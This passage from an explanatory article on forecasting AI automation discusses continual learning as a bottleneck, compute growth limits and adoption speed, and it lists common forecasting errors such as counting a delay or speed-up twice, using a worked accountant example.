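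According to Greenblatt, the speed of progress after the innovation would also depend on how much computing AI needs to learn. He estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that could learn as much as a person from the same experience with the same computing would therefore very quickly become vastly superhuman, but progress would be slower if it needed far more computing for each lesson.

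A forecaster can include this bottleneck by estimating how long adoption takes as well as when it begins. Suppose that AI systems with good notes could start replacing accountants in 2030, but each firm had to set up its own system, so the transition took ten years. A system that learned on the job and shared its lessons might not arrive until 2033 but then need only four years. That transition would finish in 2037, three years before the first, despite starting later. If the innovation arrived while the first transition was under way, it would speed up that transition too.

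Progress could also be slow in the long run. Patel argues that the compute used to train leading models, which has been growing more than fourfold a year, can't keep growing that fast beyond this decade. Progress would then depend mainly on better algorithms, and he expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall. In the two-date model, the skill curve would flatten after 2030. If a memory method arrived in 2035, the other skills might not be ready either, in which case memory would not be the only cause of the delay.

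### Common errors in these forecasts

The easiest mistake is to count the delay twice. If a forecaster defines the required skill as "does the accountant's job as well as she does after a year", that definition already includes whatever she learned during the year, so the memory condition should not be applied again. Someone who starts from Karpathy's decade and adds five years for continual learning makes the same mistake. In the worked example, applying the discount a second time would reduce 42 per cent to 29 per cent.

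Forecasters can also count a speed-up twice. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled already includes the help from AI, so it would be wrong to double that pace again because AI now helps with research. It is still reasonable to expect that help to grow.

Product names can mislead forecasters. Chatbots have had features called "memory" for years, and the first product sold as continual learning may be a weak version of it. Forecasters who treat that release as the innovation will raise *M* to 100 per cent while the accountant's system still books deposits as expenses. They would do better to write down in advance what would count, such as a learning gain that keeps growing over six months of real work and approaches that of a new employee.

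The model gives the chance of full automation, but the remaining probability can include partial automation. In the worked example, AI has the skill but not the necessary memory in 18 per cent of cases. If it can still do 80 per cent of the accounting work in those cases, the expected share of the work that it could do in 2030 is at least 56 per cent, compared with a 42 per cent chance of full automation. Someone forecasting wages or tax revenue needs the expected share, and so does someone forecasting transformative AI, which could arrive while people were still doing the tasks that AI could not.
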